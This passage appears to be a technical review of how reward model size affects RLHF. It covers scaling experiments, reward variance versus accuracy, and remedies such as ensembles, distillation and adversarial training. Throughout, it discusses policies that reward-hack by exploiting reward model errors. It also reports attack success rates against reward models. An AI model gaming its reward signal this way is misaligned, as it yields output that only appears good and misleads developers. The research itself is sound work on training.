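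The techniques made little difference with the 72B reward model. NVIDIA's own 8B policy reached a style-controlled score of 89.1 with all three and 89.4 with none, and its AIME25 score was 73.8 with them and 75.0 without. The researchers conclude that the larger model's scores were accurate and consistent enough not to need correction. The tests with the 7B reward model used a different policy, which might have been less stable anyway, so the comparison between the two reward models isn't perfectly controlled.

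Even with the 72B reward model, RLHF made the 8B policy much worse at following strict instructions such as word limits. Its score on IFEval, which tests such instructions, fell from 70.8 to 50.1, while its ordinary ArenaHard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1. The researchers attribute the drop partly to a conflict between strict rules and the qualities that people generally prefer. A later stage of training, in which a program checked the rules, more than reversed the drop. On RewardBench 2, larger reward models were not reliably better at judging precise instructions, so this problem may require a different kind of reward rather than a larger reward model.

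### Judges from 0.6B to 14B

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* tests much smaller reward models, though of a different kind. Its judges read two stories and name the better one, so they don't give each response a score that PPO or GRPO could use. The researchers instead used online DPO. At each step, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders to reduce the effect of position. If the two verdicts cancel out, the software discards the pair. Otherwise it updates the policy with the loss

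$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y^+$ is the story the judge chose and $y^-$ the other one. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the policy's own change in probability in place of a reward model's score, so training makes the chosen story more likely relative to the rejected one. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of comparisons, but online DPO keeps producing new ones, which gives the policy a chance to find and exploit the judge's errors.

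The judges were Qwen3 models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters. They trained on about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories labelled by a 32B gold model, also built from Qwen3. Some judges learned to give a verdict immediately, and others to reason first. The policies were Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 8B.

The gold model compared the finished stories, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a 400-point lead about 91%. The table gives the highest rating that a 4B policy reached with each of the three largest judges. The figure for the 4B reasoning judge comes from the reported 135-point gap between it and the verdict-only judge.

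| Judge | Verdict only | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1,488 | About 1,350 |
| 8B | 1,549 | 1,507 |
| 14B | 1,719 | 1,451 |

Replacing the 4B verdict-only judge with the 14B one added 231 points to the policy's score, enough to win about 79% of comparisons. The 14B judge was 3.5 times as large as the policy, so making the judge larger than the policy still helped. With reasoning judges, the policy's score stopped rising at 8B.

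The researchers also fitted a line to the results of 16 combinations of policy, judge size and judge type. In the fit, each doubling of the judge's size added 136 points to the policy's rating with verdict-only judges and 116 with reasoning judges. A 0.6B judge is about 2.7 doublings smaller than a 4B one, so at the verdict-only rate, a policy trained with the smaller judge would rate about 370 points lower and lose nearly 90% of comparisons with a policy trained with the larger one. This is only an estimate, and the researchers describe their slopes as a summary of a few runs, not a prediction of what another doubling would do.

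A larger policy had about the same effect as a larger judge. An 8B policy trained with a 4B verdict-only judge peaked at a rating of 1,736, almost the same as the 4B policy trained with the 14B judge. A larger judge adds cost only during training, while a larger policy costs more every time someone uses it, so the larger judge would be the cheaper way to get that rating for a policy with many users.

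With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies also peaked sooner. The 0.6B and 1.7B policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4B policy around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that policy size barely changed where quality peaked, so the safe amount of training may depend on the type of reward model or on how capable the policies are. For now, a developer who moves to a larger policy while keeping a small judge should check the policy's quality earlier in training.

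Keeping the policy close to its starting point didn't help in these experiments. The researchers trained policies with a verdict-only judge and values of $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.002, where a lower value lets the policy move further from its starting point. The lowest value gave the best peak, 1,122 points, compared with less than 400 for the highest value. A strong constraint would have avoided some exploitation of the judge but also prevented most of the improvement.

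### When the more accurate judge trained a worse policy

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size on held-out human stories. Yet the verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched pairs, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. The exception was the smallest policy, which reached 1,048 with a reasoning judge and 1,013 with a verdict-only one. In five of the eight pairs, the gap was larger than the uncertainty in the ratings could explain, although that uncertainty doesn't include variation between training runs.

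The two kinds of judge also learned differently, one by imitating correct verdicts and the other by reinforcement learning, so the reversal doesn't prove that reasoning itself made the judges worse for training.

A similar reversal occurred between versions of a single judge. The researchers saved copies of the 4B reasoning judge during its training and trained a policy with each copy. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the copy from step 250 produced a better policy than the one from step 300.

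The time at which training stops can even reverse a large difference. A policy trained with the original 4B reasoning judge, whose accuracy was only about 60%, ended at 542 points after 460 steps. A policy trained with the fully trained version of that judge ended at 501, which makes the less accurate judge look better. But the second policy had reached 803 earlier and then declined, so a developer who stopped at the right time would have done much better with the accurate judge. (These ratings come from a separate set of comparisons and can't be set against those in the table.)

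### How far the 32B evaluator can be trusted

All these ratings depend on the gold model, which learned from votes on Reddit stories. Votes reflect a story's popularity, but readers didn't directly compare the two stories in each pair. The researchers also used the same 1,000 validation prompts to test the gold model, the judges and the policies, so the three tests aren't independent.

The gold model is also a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so its scores could favour policies trained with verdict-only judges. As training makes a policy's stories less like human writing, all of these models might rely on preferences they inherited from the original Qwen3. The researchers raised this possibility but didn't test it. A comparison of the two groups of policies using a different Qwen3 judge showed no clear advantage for either.

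That second judge compared policies trained with different types of judge, so it provides no independent check on the effect of size. Part of the 14B verdict-only judge's advantage could come from its resemblance to the gold model, as with Gao and colleagues' larger proxies.

The agreement with NVIDIA's results makes it more believable that larger reward models help. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a benefit from them on ArenaHard, which GPT-4 Turbo judges, and on mathematics problems with known answers. Neither test depends on a gold model that also labelled the training data. The number of points per doubling is much less certain, particularly outside creative writing.

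### A fixed reward model and a growing policy

An older study makes the benefit of size look smaller. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained a 9B policy from the GLM-4 family with a 9B and a 32B reward model. Both reward models learned from the same data, which covered chat, mathematics and code. The researchers tried PPO and GRPO, with either four or sixteen responses to each prompt. Before RLHF, the policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, code and general knowledge. These are the averages afterwards:

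| Algorithm | Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9B | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 32B | 53.5 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 9B | 52.0 | 53.1 |
| GRPO | 32B | 53.6 | 53.9 |

With four responses per prompt, the 9B reward model produced about half the improvement of the 32B one, and with sixteen it produced more than three quarters. But with sixteen responses, the policy had to generate four times as much text, which is usually the slowest part of training. The 32B reward model with four responses did better than the 9B model with sixteen, and may well have taken less time.

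The larger reward model didn't always produce the better policy. On AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well answers suit people's preferences, the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better than the one trained with the 32B model, the opposite of NVIDIA's ArenaHard result. Hou and colleagues suggest that the 32B model had learned the noise in its preference labels. Differences in the quality of the comparisons could explain the disagreement, since a larger model can also learn more of the errors in bad labels.

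Hou and colleagues then kept the 32B reward model and changed the size of the policy. RLHF raised the average score on mathematics, code and science by 4.4% for the smallest policy (9B) but by only 1.9% for the largest (200B). The reward model's small size relative to the largest policy could explain only part of this difference, because the gains also shrank as policies grew when the reward model was 200B.

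A large policy also starts with better answers, which leaves less to improve. Gao and colleagues likewise found that their larger policy gained less from optimisation. Larger policies reached higher Elo ratings in the results for generative judges, but this is compatible with smaller gains because Elo measures a policy's final quality, not how much RLHF improved it.

This makes a small reward model harder to justify for a developer with a large policy. If even a 32B reward model adds only 1.9%, a much weaker one might add almost nothing. Shrinking the reward model would also save little compute.

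Hou and colleagues found that their reward models improved answers considerably in best-of-N sampling, but training the policy with the same reward models captured only part of that improvement. Model size didn't remove this gap either. A reward model that can pick out good answers evidently isn't always good for training a policy to write them.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

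Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the distances between them. For a prompt $x$, the direction in which a policy's weights should change to increase its average reward is

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar r(x))\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the policy's responses to that prompt. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, the first factor is close to zero for all of them. The policy then receives almost no instruction, even if the tiny differences between the scores rank every response correctly.

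Razin and colleagues measure this by the reward variance, the average squared difference between the score of a response and $\bar r(x)$. They prove that the time the policy needs to improve by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The result holds for any reward model, even a perfectly accurate one. The variance also depends on which policy generates the responses.

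In the earlier example, a reward model scores four responses 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3. A second model that scores them 0.57, 0.54, 0.47 and 0.42 has the same average but a tenth of the spread. Both models rank the responses in the same order, so their ranking accuracy is equal. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic, compares each response's score with the average of the others. It gives the best response an advantage of 0.93 with the first model and 0.093 with the second, so the policy initially learns about a tenth as fast with the second. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the standard deviation, which gives the best response an advantage of 1.2 with either model.

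GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, which corrects for a reward model whose scores are all too close together but turns trivial differences into large advantages when the spread is very small. Razin and colleagues warn that multiplying all the scores by a constant would also magnify the noise from training on a limited sample of responses. Doing so didn't change the pattern in their preliminary experiments. They report that their conclusions held in practice for GRPO as well as RLOO.

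### Testing variance against accuracy

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a high-quality reward model, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share that used the policy's own responses from none to all. They also altered ArmoRM's scores to make a sixth reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses nearly equal scores. They then used each reward model to train the same 2.8B policy with RLOO.

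| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, little separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model with little separation improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved the policy more than the true reward did. After one pass, the correlation between reward variance and the improvement in true reward was 0.83. Averaging variance with accuracy raised the correlation to 0.94.

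These results show that accuracy alone isn't enough, but they are weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among ordinary reward models. In the five that the researchers trained, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so either could explain why some produced better policies than others. The two differ most clearly in the sixth model, which the researchers built to be accurate but uninformative.

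A second experiment shows that high reward variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues used each of four publicly available reward models, with 2B to 8B parameters, to train several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its scores for the policies rose the most during training. But it was too inaccurate for this to produce a matching rise in true reward. It scored 65.4 on the original RewardBench, while another 2B model, GRM-Gemma-2-2B, scored 88.4. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

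RM-Gemma-2B was among the smallest models tested and had the most variance, so these results don't show that small reward models have too little. On RewardBench 2, small models also gave quite different scores to equally correct answers, which adds to the variance without teaching the policy anything useful. Developers therefore have at least as much reason to worry that a small model's score differences are meaningless as that they are too small.

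### How spread and accuracy combine

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, use a formula that brings the two effects together. For any measurable feature $f$ of a response, such as its length, the change in its average after a small update is approximately

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[f] \approx \eta\, \operatorname{Cov}(f, r),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the covariance is over the policy's responses to one prompt. If longer answers to the same prompt tend to score higher, the policy will write longer answers. This is how a small reward model's preference for length can turn into the behaviour that NVIDIA observed.

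The feature can also be true quality, $g$. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the initial improvement is

$$\Delta\, \mathbb{E}[g] \approx \eta\, \rho\, \sigma_g\, \sigma_r,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and true quality, $\sigma_g$ is how much the policy's responses vary in quality, and $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the scores. Changing the reward model changes only $\rho$ and $\sigma_r$. GRPO divides by $\sigma_r$, which leaves $\rho$. Here are three reward models with invented values:

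| Reward model | $\rho$ | $\sigma_r$ | Relative speed with RLOO | Relative speed with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with scores close together | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| Moderately accurate, with a wide spread | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Inaccurate, with the widest spread | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.1 |

Early in training, the policy learns fastest from the moderately accurate reward model under RLOO and from the accurate one under GRPO. The model in the last row resembles RM-Gemma-2B, whose score differences were large but too weakly related to quality.

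Wang and colleagues tested the formula by changing how much a reward model valued features such as headings and lists, then training 1.7B policies with it. Before training, they sampled responses, scored them with the old and new reward models, and calculated the covariance between each feature and the difference in score. Forecasts based on these covariances explained 82% of the change in formatting and length after 200 training steps. A developer could use the same method to compare a small reward model with a large one before training. It takes about 16 responses for each prompt, scored once by each model, and would show whether the small model is likely to make the policy's answers longer.

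### Whether moderate accuracy can be better

Some researchers go further and suggest that a moderately accurate reward model can train a better policy than a highly accurate one. Razin and colleagues cite several studies, including *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), in which more accurate reward models didn't necessarily produce stronger policies. The 4B judge saved after 250 steps is another example, and Malik and colleagues found that, above a fairly low threshold, a higher RewardBench 2 score made no visible difference after PPO. If this held generally, a small reward model's lower accuracy might not matter, or might even help.

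The evidence doesn't support a rule of preferring less accurate reward models, because the errors themselves don't help train the policy. Razin and colleagues prove that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. Their moderately accurate reward models did well because they spread out the scores of the policy's responses, and a more accurate model with the same spread would be expected to train the policy better.

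Accuracy can also look unimportant when researchers measure it on responses from models other than the policy. In the experiment with ArmoRM, the reward model trained only on other models' responses had the highest accuracy of the five on such responses, at 76.2%, but the lowest on the policy's own, at 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Such a model would look accurate on a standard benchmark and still train a bad policy, but its accuracy was low on the policy's own responses, which are the ones it scores during training.

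A less accurate reward model can speed up progress early in training, but Razin and colleagues found that true reward then levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models usually reached the same true reward with less KL divergence. Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-N sampling, which has no gradual learning to speed up.

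Short trial runs can therefore be misleading. Wang and colleagues ranked their altered reward models by how far each one's policy raised the reward model's score above its true quality. Their forecasts closely matched the ranking after about 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. Giving all the reward models the same spread at the start didn't prevent the reversal. The order held when the researchers replaced the original reward model with three ordinary upgrades, which were trained on more comparisons and in one case used a different base model. Replacing a large reward model with a small one is more like those upgrades than like deliberately changing the value of headings, so a short trial might rank the two correctly. But three upgrades are too few to rely on, so a developer should compare the policies again later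 in training, using people or a strong independent judge.

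## Ways to recover what a small reward model loses

A developer can strengthen a small reward model by curating its training data, or restrain the policy with a KL penalty and reward shaping. Among more specific remedies, an ensemble scores every response several times, which uses up part of the saving in each training step. Distillation, adversarial training and edits to the scalar head add work only before reinforcement learning begins. Most of the tests used either very small reward models from older families or modern ones about as large as the policy, so the results may not apply to a 0.6B reward model paired with an 8B policy.

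### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores the developer combines. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of the same pretrained model on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the training data. The copies make slightly different errors, so a response that one overrates by accident may get an ordinary score from the others.

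They tested three ways of combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ of $k$ reward models:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The last formula subtracts a penalty when the models disagree, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Here is an invented example with three reward models, three responses and $\lambda = 0.5$, the value that worked best in their best-of-N tests:

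| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a good answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| B, a flawed answer | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 1.30 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| C, a mediocre answer | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 |

Model 3 badly overrates response B. The mean still ranks B first, while the other two formulas rank A first and B last.

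A developer should put the reward models' scores on a common scale before combining them. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when the same constant is added to a model's scores for every response to a prompt, so each model's scores can have a different offset. Without a common scale, the lowest score might always come from the same model.

Coste and colleagues used a 1.4B policy and ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. In best-of-N sampling with the 44M models, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Over-optimisation did not occur with the ensemble's worst-case or variance-penalised score, but it did with the mean score when labels were noisy.

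In PPO, those two conservative scores reduced over-optimisation but prevented it completely only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. That penalty was a twentieth of what a single reward model needed, and it didn't noticeably hold back the policy. The scores also helped with the 1.3B reward models, which were nearly as large as the policy.

According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Eisenstein and colleagues observed in 2024 that policies still exploit errors that all members of an ensemble share. If all three models in the example had given B a score of 3.1, the mean and the minimum would both be 3.1, the variance would be zero, and every formula would choose B. Copies of the same pretrained model are likely to share many errors, including any preferences inherited from pretraining and probably a small model's reliance on style. Members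 built from different pretrained models might share fewer, but some would then have a different tokenizer from the policy.

### Five small models or one larger one

The table below compares an ensemble of five 0.6B reward models with single models of several sizes. It assumes an 8B policy and, for PPO, a 0.6B critic throughout. The savings are relative to a run with an 8B reward model and, for PPO, an 8B critic.

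| Reward model | GFLOPs per token for scoring | Weights in memory | GRPO saving | PPO saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 0.6B | 1.2 | 1.2 GB | 15% | 46% |
| Five 0.6B | 6 | 6 GB | 10% | 43% |
| One 4B | 8 | 8 GB | 8% | 42% |
| One 8B | 16 | 16 GB | 0% | 37% |

The ensemble uses up about a third of the GRPO saving but little of the PPO saving, most of which comes from the critic. It also requires training five reward models, though all five can use the same comparisons.

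A 4B model needs only 2 GFLOPs more per token than the ensemble. Among the Skywork-Reward-V2 models based on Qwen3, the 4B one scored about 7 points higher than the 0.6B one on average across seven benchmarks. Coste and colleagues preferred ensembles partly because a larger reward model would require expensive pretraining, but that argument doesn't apply if the policy's family already includes a 4B model.

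*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to testing many small reward models against one larger one. It used an ensemble of three smaller models with a variance penalty, sized so that their total capacity was comparable to the single model's. On summarisation, policies trained with the ensemble did worse than those trained with the single model in all four settings, by 7 to 26 percentage points. On general instructions, the ensemble policies did better in both settings, by about 5 and 11 points. Several of these results come from one training run each, so they aren't conclusive, but they suggest that splitting a reward model into several smaller ones can do more harm than good.

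### Distillation from a larger reward model

Distillation uses a large reward model to train a small one before reinforcement learning begins. The developer collects pairs of responses, scores them with the large model and trains the small one to reproduce the difference in score within each pair.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) gives a loss that does this. In that paper the student is the policy itself, but the same formula works for a small reward model. If the teacher's scores are $t$ and the student's are $s$, the loss for two responses to a prompt is

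$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\big[s(x,y_1) - s(x,y_2)\big] - \big[t(x,y_1) - t(x,y_2)\big]\Big)^2.$$

Suppose the teacher scores the first response 1 point higher than the second. If the student scores it 0.4 points higher, the loss is 0.36 and training widens the gap. If the student scores it 2.5 points higher, the loss is 2.25 and training narrows the gap. A binary label records only that the first response is better, so the Bradley-Terry loss would push the student's scores further apart in both cases.

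Distillation could help small reward models stop giving quite different scores to equally correct answers. A good teacher model gives those answers similar scores, and the student can learn to do the same. The training pairs of responses don't need human labels, so the developer can take as many as necessary from the policy's own outputs, where the reward model's accuracy matters most during training.

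But the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher adds half a point for headings, the student is trained to do the same. The student may also be too small to learn everything the teacher can do, especially if recognising a false statement requires a fact that a 0.6B model doesn't store. The experiments with gold and proxy reward models were a simple form of distillation, and smaller proxies still reached lower peaks. Those proxies were trained only on which response had won, so the experiments don't show how much the size of the score differences would have helped.

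Two related methods use language models, rather than large scalar reward models, as teachers. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trains a 3B reward model with a loss that accounts for how much better one response is than the other. A second term keeps the student's text predictions close to the teacher's, to stop the student's internal representations from deteriorating.

In *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards* (2025), the reward model starts from the student policy's own weights, so the two share a lineage. It learns from the teacher's judgements of which answers are correct. It also learns to score the teacher's correct answers highest, the student's correct answers next, and the student's incorrect answers lowest. This ranking might teach it to reward the teacher's style when both answers are right. Neither method directly tests whether a small scalar reward model can recover a larger one's accuracy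 by learning its score differences.

A distilled reward model takes the same compute to score responses during reinforcement learning as an undistilled model of the same size. Labelling 100,000 pairs of 500-token responses with an 8B teacher takes about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or a little under four hours on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. If the policy later writes a million responses of that length, the labelling takes about a fifth of the compute the developer saves by scoring them with a 0.6B model instead of the teacher. Reusing the student in later runs would spread the labelling compute over more responses.

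### POLAR: pretraining to tell policies apart

Policy Discriminative Learning (POLAR), the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, adds a large pretraining stage that needs no preference labels. Its researchers collected responses from many different language models. For each prompt, the reward model receives two responses, $a_1$ and $a_2$, from one language model and a third, $b$, from another. It learns to give the matching pair a higher score:

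$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2) - r(x,a_1,b)\big).$$

The first response after the prompt serves as a reference, and the score measures how closely the second resembles it. At this stage the reward model learns to recognise differences between policies, but not which policy people would prefer. The researchers applied POLAR to InternLM2.5 models that had already gone through ordinary language pretraining.

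POLAR learns human preferences in a shorter second stage of training. People rank three responses from one language model, and the best becomes the reference. The reward model learns to score the second-best response above the worst when it compares each with that reference. During RLHF, every prompt needs a reference answer, which a person or a strong language model can write.

The researchers trained reward models of 1.8B and 7B parameters, then used them with PPO to train four policies. The table gives each policy's average score on 20 benchmarks. WorldPM-72B is an ordinary reward model that doesn't use reference answers.

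| Policy | Before RLHF | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Training with POLAR-1.8B produced a better policy than training with the 72B reward model in every case, including one with a 32B policy. POLAR-1.8B was slightly worse than POLAR-7B for two of the policies and 3.6 points behind with Llama. The two POLAR models had performed similarly when ranking fixed responses, so the ranking test did not reveal a difference that mattered in training.

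The reference answers account for part of this success. To measure how much, the researchers trained InternLM3-8B with reward models that lacked the special pretraining, and with others that also lacked the references.

| Reward model | 1.8B | 7B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without references | 57.6 | 59.7 | 2.1 |
| With references, no POLAR pretraining | 59.5 | 60.8 | 1.3 |
| With references and POLAR pretraining | 62.6 | 63.2 | 0.6 |

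Reference answers raised the result with the 1.8B reward model by 1.9 points, and pretraining added another 3.2. Both gains were smaller at 7B, so the difference between the sizes shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6. This is some of the best evidence that a remedy can make up for small size, though it comes from one policy. Training the policy to imitate the references left its average almost unchanged at 56.4, so the benefit didn't come simply from having good answers to copy.

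These reward models came from a different family from the Llama and Qwen policies, so large gains evidently don't always require a lineage match.

POLAR must process the reference as well as the response. If the two are equally long, a 1.8B model needs about 7.2 GFLOPs for each response token instead of 3.6. With an 8B policy and GRPO, that lowers the saving from about 13% to 9%. Pretraining adds even more compute for anyone who can't use a ready-made model. Training a 1B model on 54 billion tokens, the upper limit in the paper's scaling experiments, would take roughly 750 hours on one A100 at 40% of its peak speed, not counting the time needed to generate the text.

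The scaling experiments covered models from 50 million to 1 billion parameters. Each doubling in size lowered the pretraining loss by about 3%. The researchers didn't report RLHF results for those models, so the success of POLAR-1.8B may not carry over to a 0.6B version.

### Retraining on the policy's new responses

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. Iterated RLHF deals with this by repeating the whole process. In each round, the current policy writes new responses, people compare them, and the developer trains a new reward model and optimises the policy against it.

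*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410M policy and reward models of 70M and 160M parameters. In place of human judges, a 7B gold model labelled responses to 1,000 instructions in each round. The researchers varied how they combined the comparisons, how they combined the reward models, and which policy they started each new round from.

Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Training on only the newest 1,000 comparisons, or on a mixed sample of the same size, also improved on the first round, so the benefit didn't come only from having more data. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold score fell below zero, but the fourth round's score stayed positive with all three methods.

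Combining the reward models from different rounds helped less. Averaging their scores didn't do clearly better than using the latest reward model alone, and neither did averaging their weights, which produces one model that needs no extra scoring. With 160M reward models, both the average score and the worst-case score improved substantially and approached the results of pooling all the data. The 160M models did better than the 70M ones throughout, so iteration didn't remove the advantage of size.

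The most reliable choice was to restart each round from the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. Continuing from the latest policy often failed to undo earlier over-optimisation. Starting from weights partway between the two policies gave steady improvement but didn't match the results of a full restart within four rounds. Gains diminished after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every design.

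Iteration can easily use up all the compute that small models save. With an 8B policy and PPO, a 0.6B reward model and critic save less than half the arithmetic, so two full rounds with them take more arithmetic than one round with 8B models. Shorter early rounds would reduce the arithmetic, but each round also needs new labels. Iteration makes more sense for a developer who plans to collect new comparisons anyway.

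### Adversarial training

A developer can look for responses that fool the reward model before the policy finds them. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, did this with 3B and 8B reward models based on Llama. During training, they made misspellings and other simple edits to responses, swapped tokens to raise the score, or inserted unrelated sentences. None of these changes should make a response better, so they penalised any increase in score:

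$$\text{penalty} = w\,\max\big(0,\; r(x,y_{\text{edited}}) - r(x,y)\big)^2,$$

where $w$ sets the strength. They also trained the model to rank responses correctly after small, deliberately harmful changes to its token embeddings.

In one test of the 3B reward model, rejected responses to 100 prompts were each edited for up to 512 steps or until they outscored the preferred response. Another test counted a success whenever an irrelevant sentence raised the score of a good response.

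| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average edits before | Average edits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word edits | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps from another language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

Training greatly improved resistance to the three attacks it included. Attacks using plausible word swaps, which the training didn't include, still nearly always succeeded, though they needed more edits. Average ranking accuracy on two ordinary benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%.

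The reward models were also harder to exploit in RLHF. Policies trained with them stayed closer to their starting point at both the 3B and 8B sizes. In comparisons judged by a language model, the 8B policy trained with the more robust reward model won 46.3% of the time and lost 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger KL penalty, it won 46.1% and lost 39.9%. These gains are modest. Each reward model was the same size as its policy, so the experiment doesn't show whether adversarial training would protect a reward model much smaller than its policy.

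This method adds no computation to scoring. Each training step needs roughly four forward and backward passes instead of one, but training a small reward model is such a minor part of RLHF that this adds little to the total. In the 13B DeepSpeed-Chat run, which took more than 13 hours, it would have raised the reward model's training time from 15 minutes to about an hour.

### Reducing the weight of fragile advantages

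Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO) leaves the reward model unchanged and changes how the policy learns from its scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* introduced it for a version of GRPO that computes a response's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the response's score, without dividing by the standard deviation. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely, so an error in the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction.

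SignCert-PO estimates how easily each sign could change. If $A_j$ is a response's advantage, $h_j$ is the vector that enters the scalar head and $\bar h$ is the average vector for the group, the smallest change in the head's weights that could reverse the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

The sign of an advantage is fragile if the reward model represents the response very differently from the others but gives it a score close to the average. The method multiplies each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ is the size of error to guard against. It sets $\epsilon$ in each batch so that a fixed share of the responses have a $\Delta_j$ smaller than $\epsilon$.

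The four responses that scored 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and −0.3 in the earlier example have an average of 0.5. With invented vector distances and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the calculation goes as follows:

| Score | Advantage | Distance from average vector | $\Delta_j$ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.10 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 0.2 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.10 |
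| −0.3 | −0.8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

The second response has an above-average score, but its sign is so fragile that the method reverses it and makes the response less likely.

The researchers built each reward model from the same pretrained model as the policy. They measured how often a gold model preferred the trained policy's answer to a human-written one.

| Task | Model | Before RLHF | Ordinary training | SignCert-PO |
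|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summarisation | Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
| Summarisation | Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

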